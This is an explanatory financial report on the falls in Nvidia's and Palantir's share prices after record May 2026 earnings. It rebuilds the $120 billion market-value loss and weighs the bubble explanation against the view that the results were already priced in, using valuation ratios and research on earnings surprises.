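# Why Nvidia and Palantir lost $120 billion in market value after strong earnings in May 2026

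## What happened in May 2026 and how the $120 billion was counted

Nvidia and Palantir are American technology companies whose shares rose enormously in the years after 2023, as investors bet on artificial intelligence. In May 2026 both reported record quarterly revenue and beat analysts' forecasts, but each company's shares fell on the trading day after its report. A columnist for The Motley Fool, an investment website, added the two losses in market value, got $120 billion, and took the total as a warning that investors expected too much of AI.

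Nvidia designs chips for AI data centres and the networking equipment that connects the chips. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, data centres brought in $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue (NVIDIA, 2026). The rest came from products for devices such as PCs, game consoles, robots and cars. Its most reliable customers are the hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest data centres. *The one number that will actually move Nvidia’s stock Wednesday night* (Roytburg, 2026) names Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and says they have no real alternative to Nvidia's chips for now, although all three are developing their own.

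Palantir sells software that large organisations use to manage and analyse their data. It has many contracts with US defence and intelligence agencies, according to the Miami Herald's *Palantir makes history in first earnings report since moving to Miami* (2026). Palantir (2026) reported revenue of $1.633 billion for the first three months of 2026, including $687 million from the US government and $595 million from American businesses. The rest, about a fifth, came from customers abroad. Both companies' revenue had grown by 85% in a year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was fifty times Palantir's, and that difference in scale accounts for most of the $120 billion.

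### The results and the forecasts

Analysts at banks and research firms forecast what a company will report. The average of their forecasts is called the consensus, and a result above it is called a beat. The title of Palantir's press release ends with the words "Crushing Consensus Expectations". Guidance is the company's own forecast of its coming results.

There is no official consensus forecast, and each data company collects its own set of forecasts, so published averages can differ slightly. The revenue forecasts for Palantir agree. Star-Telegram's *Palantir raises its full-year 2026 revenue guidance on strong U.S. government demand* (2026) gives $1.54 billion, a figure from the data company LSEG reported by the broadcaster CNBC. JBizNews' *Palantir Tops Q1 Estimates, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026) gives the same revenue, and earnings of $0.28 per share, from a different service, Benzinga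 Pro. The Nvidia forecasts differ slightly. Roytburg, writing in *Fortune* a few hours before the results, gave $78.8 billion of revenue and $1.77 per share without naming a provider for either number, while Parameter (2026) had put revenue at $78.6 billion earlier in the month. Nvidia beat both revenue forecasts by between 3.5% and 4%, so the choice of forecast matters little.

| Company and date | Measure | Company's figure | Consensus | Source of the consensus |
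|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, 4 May | Revenue, quarter to 31 March | $1.633 billion | $1.54 billion | LSEG, in Star-Telegram |
| Palantir, 4 May | Adjusted earnings per share | $0.33 | $0.28 | Benzinga Pro, in JBizNews |
| Palantir, 4 May | Revenue guidance for 2026 | $7.650–7.662 billion | $7.27 billion | LSEG, in Star-Telegram |
| Nvidia, 20 May | Revenue, quarter to 26 April | $81.6 billion | $78.8 billion | Roytburg |
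| Nvidia, 20 May | Adjusted earnings per share | $1.87 | $1.77 | Roytburg |
| Nvidia, 20 May | Revenue guidance for the next quarter | $91.0 billion, plus or minus 2% | – | – |

Adjusted earnings per share are a company's profit, excluding items its management considers unrepresentative, divided by the number of shares. The two companies adjust differently. Palantir leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. Nvidia stopped doing so this quarter, which lowered its adjusted figure by less than eight cents. Nvidia also leaves out gains on its stakes in other companies. Those gains were $15.9 billion in the quarter, which is why its profit under standard US accounting rules, $2.39 per share, was so much higher than the adjusted $1.87.

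The guidance was strong too. Palantir had previously forecast 2026 revenue of $7.182–7.198 billion, according to Briefing.com's *Palantir lower after earnings* (2026). The new range was about $466 million higher at its midpoint and 5% above the consensus. Nvidia forecast revenue of $91.0 billion for the next quarter, 11.5% more than in the record quarter it had just reported, and assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

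### Two falls, sixteen days apart

Both companies published their results after the New York market had closed, so investors' first full chance to trade on the news came the next morning. That was Tuesday 5 May for Palantir and Thursday 21 May for Nvidia.

BeInCrypto's *Palantir Shatters Records With 85% Q1 Revenue Surge, Raises FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports that Palantir's shares closed at $146.03 on Monday 4 May, up 1.36% on the day, and slipped to $142.09 in late trading that evening. On Tuesday they fell further, to $137.09 shortly before eleven in the morning according to Briefing.com, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up 0.7%. MarketBeat (2026) showed $135.72 about half an hour before the close. The shares closed at $135.91, down $10.12 from Monday, which FN2's *Earnings Intelligence* (2026) lists as a 6.9% fall.

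Nvidia's shares rose before they fell. StatMuse's *nvda stock price 2026* (2026) lists a close of $223.47 on 20 May and $219.51 on 21 May, a fall of $3.96, or about 1.8%. Between those closes, the shares traded as high as $227.40, up $3.93 from the 20 May close.

A second price service, trade.var.gg's *NVDA · FY2027-Q1 · May 20, 2026 release* (2026), lists both closing prices 26 cents lower, so the fall is the same. The prices probably differ because some services lower older prices when a company pays a dividend, and Nvidia had set one of 25 cents per share for June.

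### Rebuilding the sum

A company's market value, also called its market capitalisation, is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. The loss of market value on a given day is therefore the fall in the price multiplied by the same number:

- Palantir, 5 May: $10.12 × 2.4 billion shares = $24.3 billion
- Nvidia, 21 May: $3.96 × 24.2 billion shares = $95.8 billion

Together that makes $120.1 billion.

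The share counts are approximate, but small differences in them barely change the total. Palantir averaged 2.394 billion shares during its quarter. Nvidia averaged 24.286 billion, but it spent $19.3 billion buying back its own shares over the same period, so the number in May was probably slightly lower. This report therefore uses 24.2 billion. With the diluted count, which includes shares that employees and others may yet receive, Palantir's loss is $26.0 billion, Nvidia's is $96.6 billion and the total is $122.6 billion.

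Nvidia accounts for four fifths of the money. Palantir had by far the worse day, with a percentage fall nearly four times as large, but before the results its whole market value was only about $350 billion, against roughly $5.4 trillion for Nvidia. A reader who pictures two companies stumbling side by side has the wrong picture: the $120 billion is mostly a small percentage of a very large number. (How unusual either percentage was for a day after results is a separate matter.)

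Adding the two losses leaves out the sixteen days between the falls, when Nvidia's shares rose from $196.50 on 5 May to $223.47 on 20 May. From 4 May, the evening of Palantir's results, to the close on 21 May, after its own fall, Nvidia gained about $21 per share, or some $509 billion. That is more than Palantir's entire market value, so the two companies together were worth more at the end of the period than at the start, whatever Palantir's shares did.

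The total also depends heavily on which days are counted. On 5 May, when Nvidia had no results of its own to report, its shares fell $1.98. That took about $48 billion off its market value, twice what Palantir lost in the same session, but the $120 billion doesn't include it. It also leaves out Nvidia's fall of another $4.18 on Friday 22 May, which was slightly larger than the fall on the day after its results. Counting two days for Nvidia instead of one would have put that company's loss alone at $197 billion. One trading day is still a sensible convention for measuring a reaction to news, since later prices also reflect other news.

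### Price against sales and profit

Investors can't tell from market value alone whether a share is cheap or expensive, so they usually compare market value with revenue or profit. The price-to-sales ratio is market value divided by a year's revenue, and the price-to-earnings ratio is market value divided by a year's profit. Either ratio can be trailing, based on the past year, or forward, based on a forecast year.

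On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Stock Unlock's *NVDA* (2026) listed the company's market value as $5.37 trillion, 21 times its trailing revenue and 34 times its trailing profit. Its forward price-to-earnings ratio was lower, at 26, because analysts expected profit to keep growing. Palantir's shares were much more expensive by the same measures. At its closing price on 5 May, the company was worth about $326 billion, nearly 43 times the revenue it had just forecast for 2026.

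Price-to-earnings ratios can be out of date in the week of an earnings report, as Palantir's was. MarketBeat showed a ratio of 216 that afternoon. Given the share price, that ratio implies a profit of about 63 cents per share, which was Palantir's profit for 2025 and so left out the quarter it had announced the evening before. Adding the new quarter's 34 cents and removing the 8 cents from the same quarter a year earlier raises the yearly profit to 89 cents per share and lowers the ratio by nearly a third, to about 150. The shares were very expensive at either ratio.

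### Why the loss is not cash

Neither company lost cash when its market value fell, though headlines about "lost" billions can suggest otherwise. When an investor sells a share on the stock market, another investor pays for it, and the company that issued it neither pays nor receives anything.

Palantir could not have lost $24.3 billion in cash on 5 May, because it had never had that much. At the end of March, it held $8.0 billion in cash and short-term US government debt, and its total assets were $10.2 billion. Nvidia had more, but its $80.6 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of April was also less than the market value it lost. The fall in its share price did not reduce the $50.3 billion in cash that its operations had brought in during the quarter it had just reported.

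On each day, investors traded some of the shares at a lower price, and market value applies that price to all of them. About 203 million Nvidia shares were traded on 21 May, according to StatMuse, which is less than 1% of the total even if no share was traded twice. Those trades were worth roughly $45 billion, less than half of the $95.8 billion "loss". The other 99% of shares fell in value on paper without being traded.

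The loss was real for those owners, since they could have sold for more a day earlier. Someone with 100 Nvidia shares lost $396 that day but was still up $2,301 since 5 May. A lower share price can also affect the company indirectly. Palantir recorded $202 million of pay in shares in the quarter, and staff who receive shares notice when the price drops. But a lower price helps a company that is buying back its own stock, because the same money buys more shares. Nvidia's board had approved another $80 billion of purchases on 18 May.

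### Where the figure came from

The Motley Fool published the column on 27 May, six days after Nvidia's fall and more than three weeks after Palantir's. Both losses were already known, but the column added them together. This combined a bad day for one company and a mildly disappointing one for the other into a single large number, which the column used to argue that AI shares might be in a bubble.

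Feedbagel, a website that summarises other outlets' articles, misreported the $120 billion loss as a gain. It lists Sean Williams's column as *Nvidia and Palantir's $120 Billion Rally Raises Concerns About Unrealistic AI Expectations*, and its summary describes a "combined $120 billion market cap surge" that could be a sign of overvaluation. The summary roughly preserves the column's conclusion but bases it on the opposite of the event Williams described.

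The slip is easy to miss because a $120 billion surge sounds as alarming as a $120 billion loss and fits a story about a bubble better. But a surge of that size would have looked strangely small to anyone following prices that month, because Nvidia alone had gained about $550 billion in the four trading days to 11 May, by Parameter's estimate.

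## The view that the falls were a warning about AI share prices

Williams's column treats the two falls as signs of a bubble, a period when investors pay far more for shares than the companies' future profits will justify. The strong results make this view more persuasive, because if shares fall even after results that good, investors may already have paid for more growth than any company could deliver.

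Williams argues that new technologies since the internet have each gone through an early bubble, so AI probably will too. He adds that price-to-sales ratios above 30 have marked past bubbles. Palantir's ratio was above 100 at the start of 2026, and Nvidia's passed 30 in November 2025. The American market as a whole also looked expensive. The Shiller ratio, which compares the price of the S&P 500 with ten years of profits, had passed 42.

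The historical argument is the least rigorous part of this view, and it is harder to check than the ratios. Investors remember the technologies that had bubbles better than the ones that didn't, and even a perfect record wouldn't show whether AI shares were near their peak or halfway up.

### Thirty times sales

Suppose a company keeps half of its revenue as profit, which very few do. At 30 times sales, its shares cost 60 times its yearly profit. If it keeps a fifth, they cost 150 times. A buyer at that price is relying on revenue to multiply.

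Palantir was worth far more than 30 times its revenue even after its shares fell. Its revenue for 2025 was $4.48 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Replacing the first quarter of 2025 with the first quarter of 2026 gives revenue of about $5.2 billion for the 12 months to March 2026. At $326 billion, the company was worth about 62 times that amount.

Nvidia traded at 21 times revenue. Growth alone can lower the ratio from 30 to 21, if revenue rises by 43% while the share price stays the same. By the column's threshold, only Palantir still looked like a bubble when the column appeared.

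### What Palantir would have to achieve

How much revenue would Palantir need to trade at 10 times sales, if its market value stayed at $326 billion? The answer is $32.6 billion, about 4.3 times the midpoint of its guidance for 2026. The time that takes depends on how fast the company grows after this year:

| Yearly growth after 2026 | Revenue in 2030 | $326 billion divided by 2030 revenue | Years after 2026 to reach $32.6 billion |
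|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $15.9 billion | 20.5 | 7.9 |
| 30% | $21.9 billion | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| 40% | $29.4 billion | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| 50% | $38.8 billion | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Growth of 40% a year would be a sharp slowdown for Palantir, whose guidance for 2026 implies 71%. The analysts cited in the Miami Herald expect faster growth than 40%. They forecast revenue of $38.28 billion in 2030, which requires growth of just under 50% a year.

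But shareholders earn nothing in this example, because the price never rises. For them to earn 10% a year, Palantir's market value would have to reach about $477 billion by 2030. At 10 times sales, that would require $47.7 billion of revenue, or growth of 58% a year, which is more than the analysts expect. Palantir also pays its staff partly in new shares, so the price of each share would rise more slowly than the company's market value.

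The choice of 10 times sales matters as much as the growth rate. In the first quarter of 2026, Palantir kept about half of its revenue as profit. If it could sustain that, 10 times sales would be 20 times profit, which is less than investors were paying for the average large American company. At 15 times sales, or 30 times profit, Palantir would need $21.7 billion in annual sales to justify its May price, which it would reach by 2030 if it grew by 30% a year. The price was not absurd, but shareholders would probably lose money if Palantir grew by 20% a year for four years, which would normally count as a success.

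### Michael Burry's criticism

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thought Palantir was worth far less than its market value. He opened a short position on 4 May, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

He also compared Palantir with defence contractors, according to a second-hand account in SentiSense's *Palantir Stock Drops After Earnings Despite Strong Q1 Results*. For about $350 billion, Palantir's market value before the fall, an investor could instead buy Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris together, which have earnings and assets that Palantir can't match.

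The comparison shows how much Palantir's price depends on expectations about its future, but it is weaker evidence that the price is wrong. None of the four contractors is growing at close to 85% a year, and Palantir isn't only a defence company, since American businesses provided more than a third of its revenue in the quarter.

Burry had set out a longer case against Palantir in February, in an essay called *Palantir's New Clothes* (Burry, 2026). He argued that Palantir was an ordinary consulting firm that investors had mistaken for a leader in AI, according to Oninvest's *A naked king in an AI world*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michael Burry Says Palantir Is Worth $46. The Stock Trades at $130* (2026) reports that he valued the shares at $46, with a low estimate of $21. In April he put their value at "well under $50", according to Quartz (2026).

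In a post on 2 June, quoted in Barchart's *Michael Burry Takes Aim at Palantir Stock Again*, he wrote that Palantir traded at about 16 times its "IV15". The Miami Herald explains this as a multiple of the company's intrinsic value, meaning what he thinks the business is worth. The shares were at about $152 that day, which implies a value of roughly $9.50 a share, a fifth of his February estimate. The two estimates probably assume different returns for the investor (the 15 may stand for 15% a year). Even so, both are rough, because small changes in assumed growth or required return make an enormous difference when most of a company's profits lie many years ahead.

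Burry also stood to gain if other investors agreed with him. Besides the short position, he held put options on Palantir, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. This incentive doesn't make him wrong, and the owners of Palantir shares have the opposite one.

His explanation for the fall differs from the column's. Burry (2026) wrote in *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026* that Palantir was growing more slowly than businesses' adoption of AI. He believed that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, were starting to compete with it. This argument depends on AI spreading quickly. If Burry is right, Palantir's shares are overpriced because other companies will do the work, and that could happen even if investors' hopes for AI as a whole turn out to be too low. He had also bet against Nvidia, so he had wider concerns about AI shares, but his case against Palantir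 doesn't require a bubble.

### The Shiller ratio

The column's last piece of evidence concerns the whole market. An ordinary price-to-earnings ratio can mislead when profits are unusually high or low. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, for example, the ratio for large American companies rose above 100 because profits fell faster than share prices (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

The Shiller ratio, also known as the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio or CAPE, reduces this problem by averaging profits over ten years. The calculation has three steps:

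1. Take the past ten years of profits for the companies in the S&P 500 and convert them into today's money.
2. Average them.
3. Divide the index's current price by that average.

Long before the economist Robert Shiller made the measure famous, the investors Benjamin Graham and David Dodd had suggested averaging profits over several years.

Advisor Perspectives calculated a ratio of 39.5 for June 2026, compared with a long-run average of 17.8 and a record of 44.2 in December 1999, just before the internet bubble burst. The column's figure of more than 42 in May looks a little high. Fisher Investments' *Escape from CAPE Fear(s)* reports that the ratio passed 40 in May and was 42.06 on 18 August. *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), from The Culled Criterion, puts it near 39 in early November. Recent profits are partly estimates, so different services can publish different ratios for the same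 month. The exact number hardly affects the argument, because the ratio has been above its June level for only about 1% of its history.

The Shiller ratio is high partly because profits have grown. The ordinary trailing ratio in June was 25.3. Since both ratios use the same price, the past year's profits must have been about 56% above the ten-year average (39.5 ÷ 25.3 = 1.56). If profits stay where they are, the average will catch up and the Shiller ratio will drift down without any fall in share prices. If the AI boom has lifted profits only temporarily, the ten-year average is the better guide. Investors can't tell from the ratio which of these is true.

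The two kinds of ratio moved further apart later in the year. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) reported on 20 November that forward price-to-earnings ratios were well down, especially for the "Magnificent 7", a group of large technology companies that includes Nvidia. The Shiller ratio was still very high.

### What the ratio can predict

The ratio has a respectable record over long periods. *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* recounts that in 1998, Shiller and John Campbell found that it helped to forecast the stock market's returns, after inflation, over the following ten years. Jacobs Levy Center's *Are Stocks Too High?* (2018) also shows that between 1926 and 2017, higher starting ratios were followed by lower average returns over the next decade.

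Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, applied a model of this kind to a ratio of 40.3. It forecast that the S&P 500 would return 1.3% a year before inflation for the next 16 years, or about 23% in total. That would be a poor return, but it could come from a crash followed by a recovery or from 16 years of slow growth without a crash.

The ratio is much less useful over short periods. Fisher Investments compared the ratio's level at the start of each bear market, or long fall in share prices, since 1925. Four of them, including those of 1987 and 1990, began when the ratio was below its median. Shares fell by 60% over the five years after March 1937, when the ratio was only 22, but fell much less after January 2022, when it was almost 37. Webull (2026) puts the later fall at about 19% for the S&P 500, after the ratio had peaked in October 2021, and takes it as evidence that high ratios come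 before trouble. They sometimes do, but an investor may have to wait a long time for prices to fall.

In December 1996, Shiller briefed Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US central bank, about the high ratio. Two days later Greenspan gave a speech asking whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. A bubble did follow, but American shares more than doubled before it burst over three years later. The ratio has also been high for most of the past decade. Leger puts its ten-year average at 32.6, about the level it reached before the crash of 1929. UBS (2025) found that even the ratio's link with long-run returns was loose, and warned that investors who relied on such measures alone would have stayed out of the market for much of the past 30 years.

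Fisher and UBS both manage money for clients, so they have a commercial reason to prefer that people stay invested. Leger, whose long-run forecast is very gloomy, is harder to suspect of that bias, but agrees that the ratio is of little use for predicting the next one to five years. The ratio therefore can't explain why two companies' shares fell on particular days in May.

### One warning for two companies

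A price-to-sales ratio ignores how much of each dollar of revenue a company keeps. Comparing the price with both sales and profit gives a fuller picture of the two companies after their falls:

| Price compared with | Palantir, 5 May | Nvidia, 21 May |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing revenue | about 62 | 21 |
| Forward revenue | 43 | about 15 |
| Trailing profit | about 150 | 34 |
| Forward profit | about 90 | 26 |

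In these ratios, Nvidia's forward revenue is its guidance for the next quarter multiplied by four, which assumes no growth after that. Palantir's forward ratio of 90 is an estimate. It combines the 5 May share price with the profit forecast behind a ratio of 72 that the Miami Herald gave later, when the shares cost about $107. Nvidia's trailing profit includes the $15.9 billion gain on its stakes in other companies. Without that gain, its trailing ratio would be nearer 38.

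Palantir was about three times as expensive as Nvidia on every forward measure, and more than four times as expensive on trailing profit. Nvidia's ratio of 34 was about a third higher than the S&P 500's ratio of 25.3 in June. That is a modest premium for a company whose revenue had grown by 85% in a year, and it is hard to call Nvidia's share price a bubble unless its profits are in doubt.

The falls might have been a warning about AI share prices. A price-to-earnings ratio is often lowest when a company's profits are near their peak, because investors already expect them to shrink. If Nvidia's profit turned out to be half the forecast, its forward ratio of 26 would have been 52 on actual earnings. So someone who thinks Nvidia was overpriced has to argue that its customers will cut their spending on AI, which can't be judged from its price ratios. Palantir's shares could disappoint even if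 its profits keep growing quickly for years.

### The bulls' reply

After Palantir's results, several analysts kept or raised their estimates of what the shares would be worth. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush kept his target of $230, MarketBeat reports, and Rosenblatt Securities raised its target from $200 to $225. Both targets were more than 65% above the closing price on 5 May. In the later Miami Herald count, 13 of 21 analysts recommended buying Palantir, six holding and two selling. Analysts rarely recommend selling, so the count is weak evidence, but it does show that Burry's view was far from the usual one.

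The bulls' better argument is that analysts expected Palantir's adjusted earnings to grow from $0.75 per share in 2025 to $8.56 in 2030. At 30 times that profit, each share would cost about $257, 89% more than on 5 May. An investor who bought that day and waited four years would earn about 17% a year.

To meet these forecasts, Palantir would have to increase its revenue more than eightfold in five years and its profit more than elevenfold, so it would need to keep a larger share of its revenue as profit while it grew. If profit came to half the forecast and investors paid 20 times that profit for the shares, they would be worth $86, a loss of 37%. Both outcomes seem plausible. The bulls and Burry mostly disagree about how big Palantir will be in 2030, and one more good quarter could not settle that.

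The bulls can point to Nvidia's profits. They also argue that its shares are cheap compared with those of other chipmakers, but this is a weaker reply to Williams because a bubble in AI would probably have inflated those companies' share prices too.

### What a one-day fall adds

Investors could see all the evidence for the valuation argument before the results. Palantir's shares had already fallen by about 18%, or about $32, between the start of the year and the close on 4 May. They fell another $10 on 5 May. For anyone who believed in February that the shares were worth $46, that day's fall closed only about a tenth of the gap between the price and that value, which is too little to describe as a bubble bursting.

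Palantir became cheaper relative to its expected sales, but over two fifths of the change came from its higher guidance rather than its lower share price. The company was worth about 48 times the revenue that analysts expected for 2026 before the announcement, and 43 times the revenue in its new guidance afterwards. Nvidia's 1.8% fall moved its forward price-to-earnings ratio of 26 by about half a point.

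A fall after good news is some evidence for the bubble view, because it is what one would expect if the share price had been too high. But investors could also have sold because they had expected even better results or disliked something in the accounts, and a single price change doesn't show which reason is correct. Palantir's fall would have been stronger evidence if it had spread to other AI companies, since the column's warning was about AI shares in general.

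Palantir's fall barely spread to the wider market. On 5 May, the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 both closed at record highs, as Burry noted in the same post in which he celebrated Palantir's fall. Nvidia's shares slipped by 1% that day, then rose by 14% over the next two weeks.

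## The view that the good results were already in the price

Share prices can fall after good news even when investors had valued a company sensibly. Supporters of this explanation agree with Williams that investors expected a great deal from Nvidia and Palantir, but they explain the falls without a bubble. If results are slightly worse than investors had good reason to expect, the price should drop slightly, and both the old price and the new one can be fair.

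People who buy a share are paying for profits that the company hasn't earned yet, so the price depends on forecasts. When investors start to expect a strong quarter, they pay more for the shares straight away, and the price rises weeks before the company reports. By the day of the announcement, the price already reflects the results they expect. If nothing else happens that day, it moves only if the actual results differ from those expectations, so good results lower the price when investors expected better ones.

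*Surprise! How to play the earnings game* (La Monica, 2002) describes two technology companies that had each just reported profits 40% above the consensus. Shares in Mercury Interactive, a software company, rose nearly 20% the next day, while shares in Rambus, a semiconductor company, fell 1.4%. Investors had already expected good results from Rambus, whose shares had jumped more than 5% on the day of its announcement, before the results came out. They had not expected them from Mercury, whose shares had dropped 15% before its results, after other software companies warned of weak sales.

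### Nvidia's guidance and a toy example

Analysts' forecasts for Nvidia's next-quarter revenue averaged $87 billion and ran as high as $96 billion, according to King (2026), in *Nvidia gets tepid reaction to forecast, boosts investor rewards*. Nvidia's guidance of $91 billion was 4.6% above the average and 5.2% below the highest forecast. King wrote that the guidance disappointed investors who were used to Nvidia far exceeding expectations.

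A toy example, with invented odds and prices, shows how guidance can beat the consensus and still lower the share price. Suppose investors think there are only two possibilities, and that each is equally likely:

- Nvidia's guidance is $96 billion, and a share is worth $228.
- Nvidia's guidance is $91 billion, and a share is worth $220.

Before the announcement, a share is worth the average of the two prices:

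0.5 × $228 + 0.5 × $220 = $224

Nvidia then announces $91 billion, $4 billion more than the analysts' average, but the share price falls 1.8%, from $224 to $220. Nobody trading in this example expected $87 billion, so beating that number doesn't affect the price.

The size of the fall depends on how confident investors were:

| Odds of $96 billion | Price beforehand | Change if guidance is $96 billion | Change if guidance is $91 billion |
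|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $222.00 | +$6.00 | −$2.00 |
| 50% | $224.00 | +$4.00 | −$4.00 |
| 75% | $226.00 | +$2.00 | −$6.00 |
| 90% | $227.20 | +$0.80 | −$7.20 |

The more certain investors are of good results, the less the share price rises when the company delivers them and the more it falls when it doesn't. Shares in a company that almost always does well can therefore seem to rise too little after good results and fall too far after small disappointments.

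The prices in the example were chosen to be close to Nvidia's real ones, so the match is no evidence that investors thought this way. The range of forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the $96 billion figure may have come from a single analyst and was probably a forecast of the revenue Nvidia would eventually report, which is usually higher than its guidance. Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya calculated that Nvidia's last ten beats had averaged 7–8% above guidance, as *AI Trade Faces Make-Or-Break Moment* (2026) reported the day before the results. Another beat of that size would turn guidance of $91 billion into revenue of $97–98 billion, so even the most optimistic analyst had no clear reason to be disappointed.

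### Why investors can expect more than the consensus

Companies beat the consensus far more often than they miss it. By 11 May 2026, 89% of S&P 500 companies had reported first-quarter results, and 84% of those had beaten the consensus for earnings per share (Butters, 2026, *Market Is Punishing Negative EPS Surprises More Than Average for Q1*). The average over the previous five years was 78%. An investor who expected results to match the consensus would usually have guessed too low.

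This happens partly because companies steer analysts towards forecasts they can beat. Lawrence Brown, an accounting researcher at Georgia State University, found that small misses fell from 21.8% to 11.8% of results between 1984 and 1999. When La Monica interviewed him in 2002, a little over 60% of companies were beating forecasts. Brown already thought investors had learned to expect this, and said a little good news was "not as good as it used to be".

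The consensus can also be out of date. It gives equal weight to forecasts that analysts made at different times, while investors can act on new information within minutes.

Nvidia's investors had particularly good reasons to expect it to beat forecasts. It had done so in 21 of its last 23 quarters, and Roytburg called another beat "almost a given" a few hours before the results. Arya estimated from the size of past beats that revenue for the quarter to April would be $83–84 billion, above the consensus of $78.67 billion. Revenue was $81.6 billion, which beat the consensus but was 2–3% short of Arya's estimate.

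His estimate also implies that Nvidia's guidance for the quarter was about $78 billion. The company beat that by less than 5%, compared with its usual 7–8%. Investors who expected a beat of the usual size had some reason to be disappointed, even though the quarter was a record.

### Signs of high hopes before the results

Nvidia's shares rose 4.39% on 14 May to close at a record $235.74, according to Financial News (2026). The rise followed reports that the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Schwab Network's *Stock Market Today* (2026). Six days later, Nvidia published guidance that assumed no revenue from such sales.

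Nvidia's shares had lost the whole gain from the jump before the company published its results. The price on 13 May, before the jump, must have been about $226, and by 20 May it was down to $223.47. Either investors' hopes about China had faded by then or other bad news had outweighed them, so the omission of China from the guidance may not explain why investors sold after the results.

The 14% rise between 5 and 20 May is better evidence that investors had high hopes. But King reported that Nvidia had gained 20% since the start of the year, less than most large chipmakers, so investors were keen on the whole industry rather than on Nvidia in particular.

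Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers also found great enthusiasm for chipmakers. In May, 73% of respondents named "long global semiconductors" (owning chipmakers' shares in the hope that they will rise) as the most crowded trade, up from 24% in April, according to Trustnet. No trade had ever scored higher in the survey. Between 8 and 14 May, 170 managers, who together managed $461 billion, answered the global questions (Hartnett and Shelekhin, *In It to Win It*, 2026).

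A crowded trade can be risky because most people who want the shares already own them. Few buyers are left to respond to good news, and many owners could sell after bad news. Arya made a similar point about Nvidia, which about 78% of active fund managers owned.

However, the survey question is about what other investors are doing, not what managers own or what they expect Nvidia to report. The same survey's figures for managers' own holdings are more direct. In April, the share of managers holding more technology stocks than usual was 14 percentage points larger than the share holding fewer. The gap grew to 33 points in May, which is a big change in a month, although the figures cover the whole technology sector.

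Crowding is also a poor guide to when prices will fall. The share of managers who named semiconductors as the most crowded trade rose to 80% in the next month's survey, after Nvidia's fall, interactive investor reported in *Why fund managers are still bullish*.

### Jensen Huang's complaint

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had complained about investors' expectations in November 2025. Nvidia had reported record results, and its shares rose by as much as 5% the next day before closing about 3% lower. Huang told employees that investors would see a bad quarter as evidence of an AI bubble and accuse Nvidia of fuelling the bubble after a great one. *Nvidia CEO says the company is in a no-win situation* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his remarks from a recording that Business Insider had reviewed.

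This complaint differs from the view that good results were already in the price. If great results frighten investors because they suggest that customers are spending too much on AI, guidance of $96 billion would have lowered Nvidia's share price too, whereas in the toy example it would have raised it. Huang came closer to the expectations view when he said that if Nvidia missed by a little, "people think the whole story is broken". He was trying to reassure his staff after a bad day for the shares, so he had a reason to blame investors' expectations rather than Nvidia's results.

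### Were Palantir's beats shrinking?

For Palantir, the main evidence comes from Tiernan Ray, who runs The Technology Letter, a newsletter for investors. He said Palantir was still beating expectations, but by smaller margins than before, so investors were paying a lower multiple of its earnings. DeFotis quotes him in *3 Reasons Why PLTR Stock Is Lower Despite Earnings Beat* without giving figures for earlier quarters. She also quotes the bank RBC, which put the revenue beat in May at 5.9%. That beat was larger than Nvidia's, but one quarter's figure can't show whether Palantir's beats were shrinking.

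Smaller beats don't necessarily mean that a company is doing worse. Palantir's year-over-year revenue growth rose from 70% in the last quarter of 2025 to 85% in the first quarter of 2026. If its beats did shrink as its growth sped up, analysts were probably just getting better at forecasting its results. Investors who had noticed the trend would also have expected a smaller beat in May and been less disappointed by it.

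Ray described a gradual decline in Palantir's valuation, which fits the stock's 18% fall earlier in the year better than a sudden drop on 5 May. The earlier fall is also evidence against the view that investors' hopes for Palantir were rising before the results, as they seem to have been for Nvidia. Palantir's high share price is weak evidence of what investors expected from this quarter.

### Research on beats and share prices

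Shares often fall after companies beat forecasts. *Earnings Surprise "Materiality" as Measured by Stock Returns* (Kinney, Burgstahler and Martin, 2002) compared the share returns of companies grouped by how far their annual profits were above or below analysts' forecasts, using data from 1992 to 1997. An earlier version of the study covered more than 22,000 sets of forecasts and results, according to the University of Texas Business School's *Study Shows "Earnings Surprise" Often Does Not Result in Material Stock Price* (1999). Over the seven days around the announcement, 43% of the companies that beat forecasts had negative returns, and 46% of those that missed had positive ones.

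In the published paper, the researchers also considered a trader who knew in advance how far each company would beat or miss its forecast. The trader's chance of making money on a single company was never higher than 62.2%, whatever the size of the surprise. Returns varied widely among companies with the same surprise. Very large surprises also moved prices by less than their size would suggest, which the researchers linked to how much analysts had disagreed in their forecasts.

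If the 43% rate still applied in 2026 and the two companies' shares moved independently, both would fall about 18% of the time (0.43 × 0.43) when the companies beat forecasts. That isn't rare, and Williams chose these two from the hundreds of companies that reported results that season, after seeing their shares fall. The comparison is rough because the study used annual results and a seven-day period, and it can't show why the shares fell.

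The more recent figures from Butters fit the expectations view well. He measured price changes from two days before each announcement to two days after it:

| Result | First quarter of 2026 | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share above consensus | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| Earnings per share below consensus | −4.9% | −2.9% |

As in the last row of the toy example, good news was likely and brought a small gain, while bad news brought a large loss. The 84% of companies that beat the consensus gained 1.1% on average and the other 16% lost 4.9%, so the average change across all companies was only about +0.1%. The five-year figures give the same result. (This counts companies that exactly matched the consensus as misses.) Investors as a group seem to have allowed for how common beats are.

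Companies' total profits for the quarter were 18.2% above forecasts, compared with a five-year average of 7.3%, but the average share-price gain after a company beat forecasts rose by only a tenth of a percentage point.

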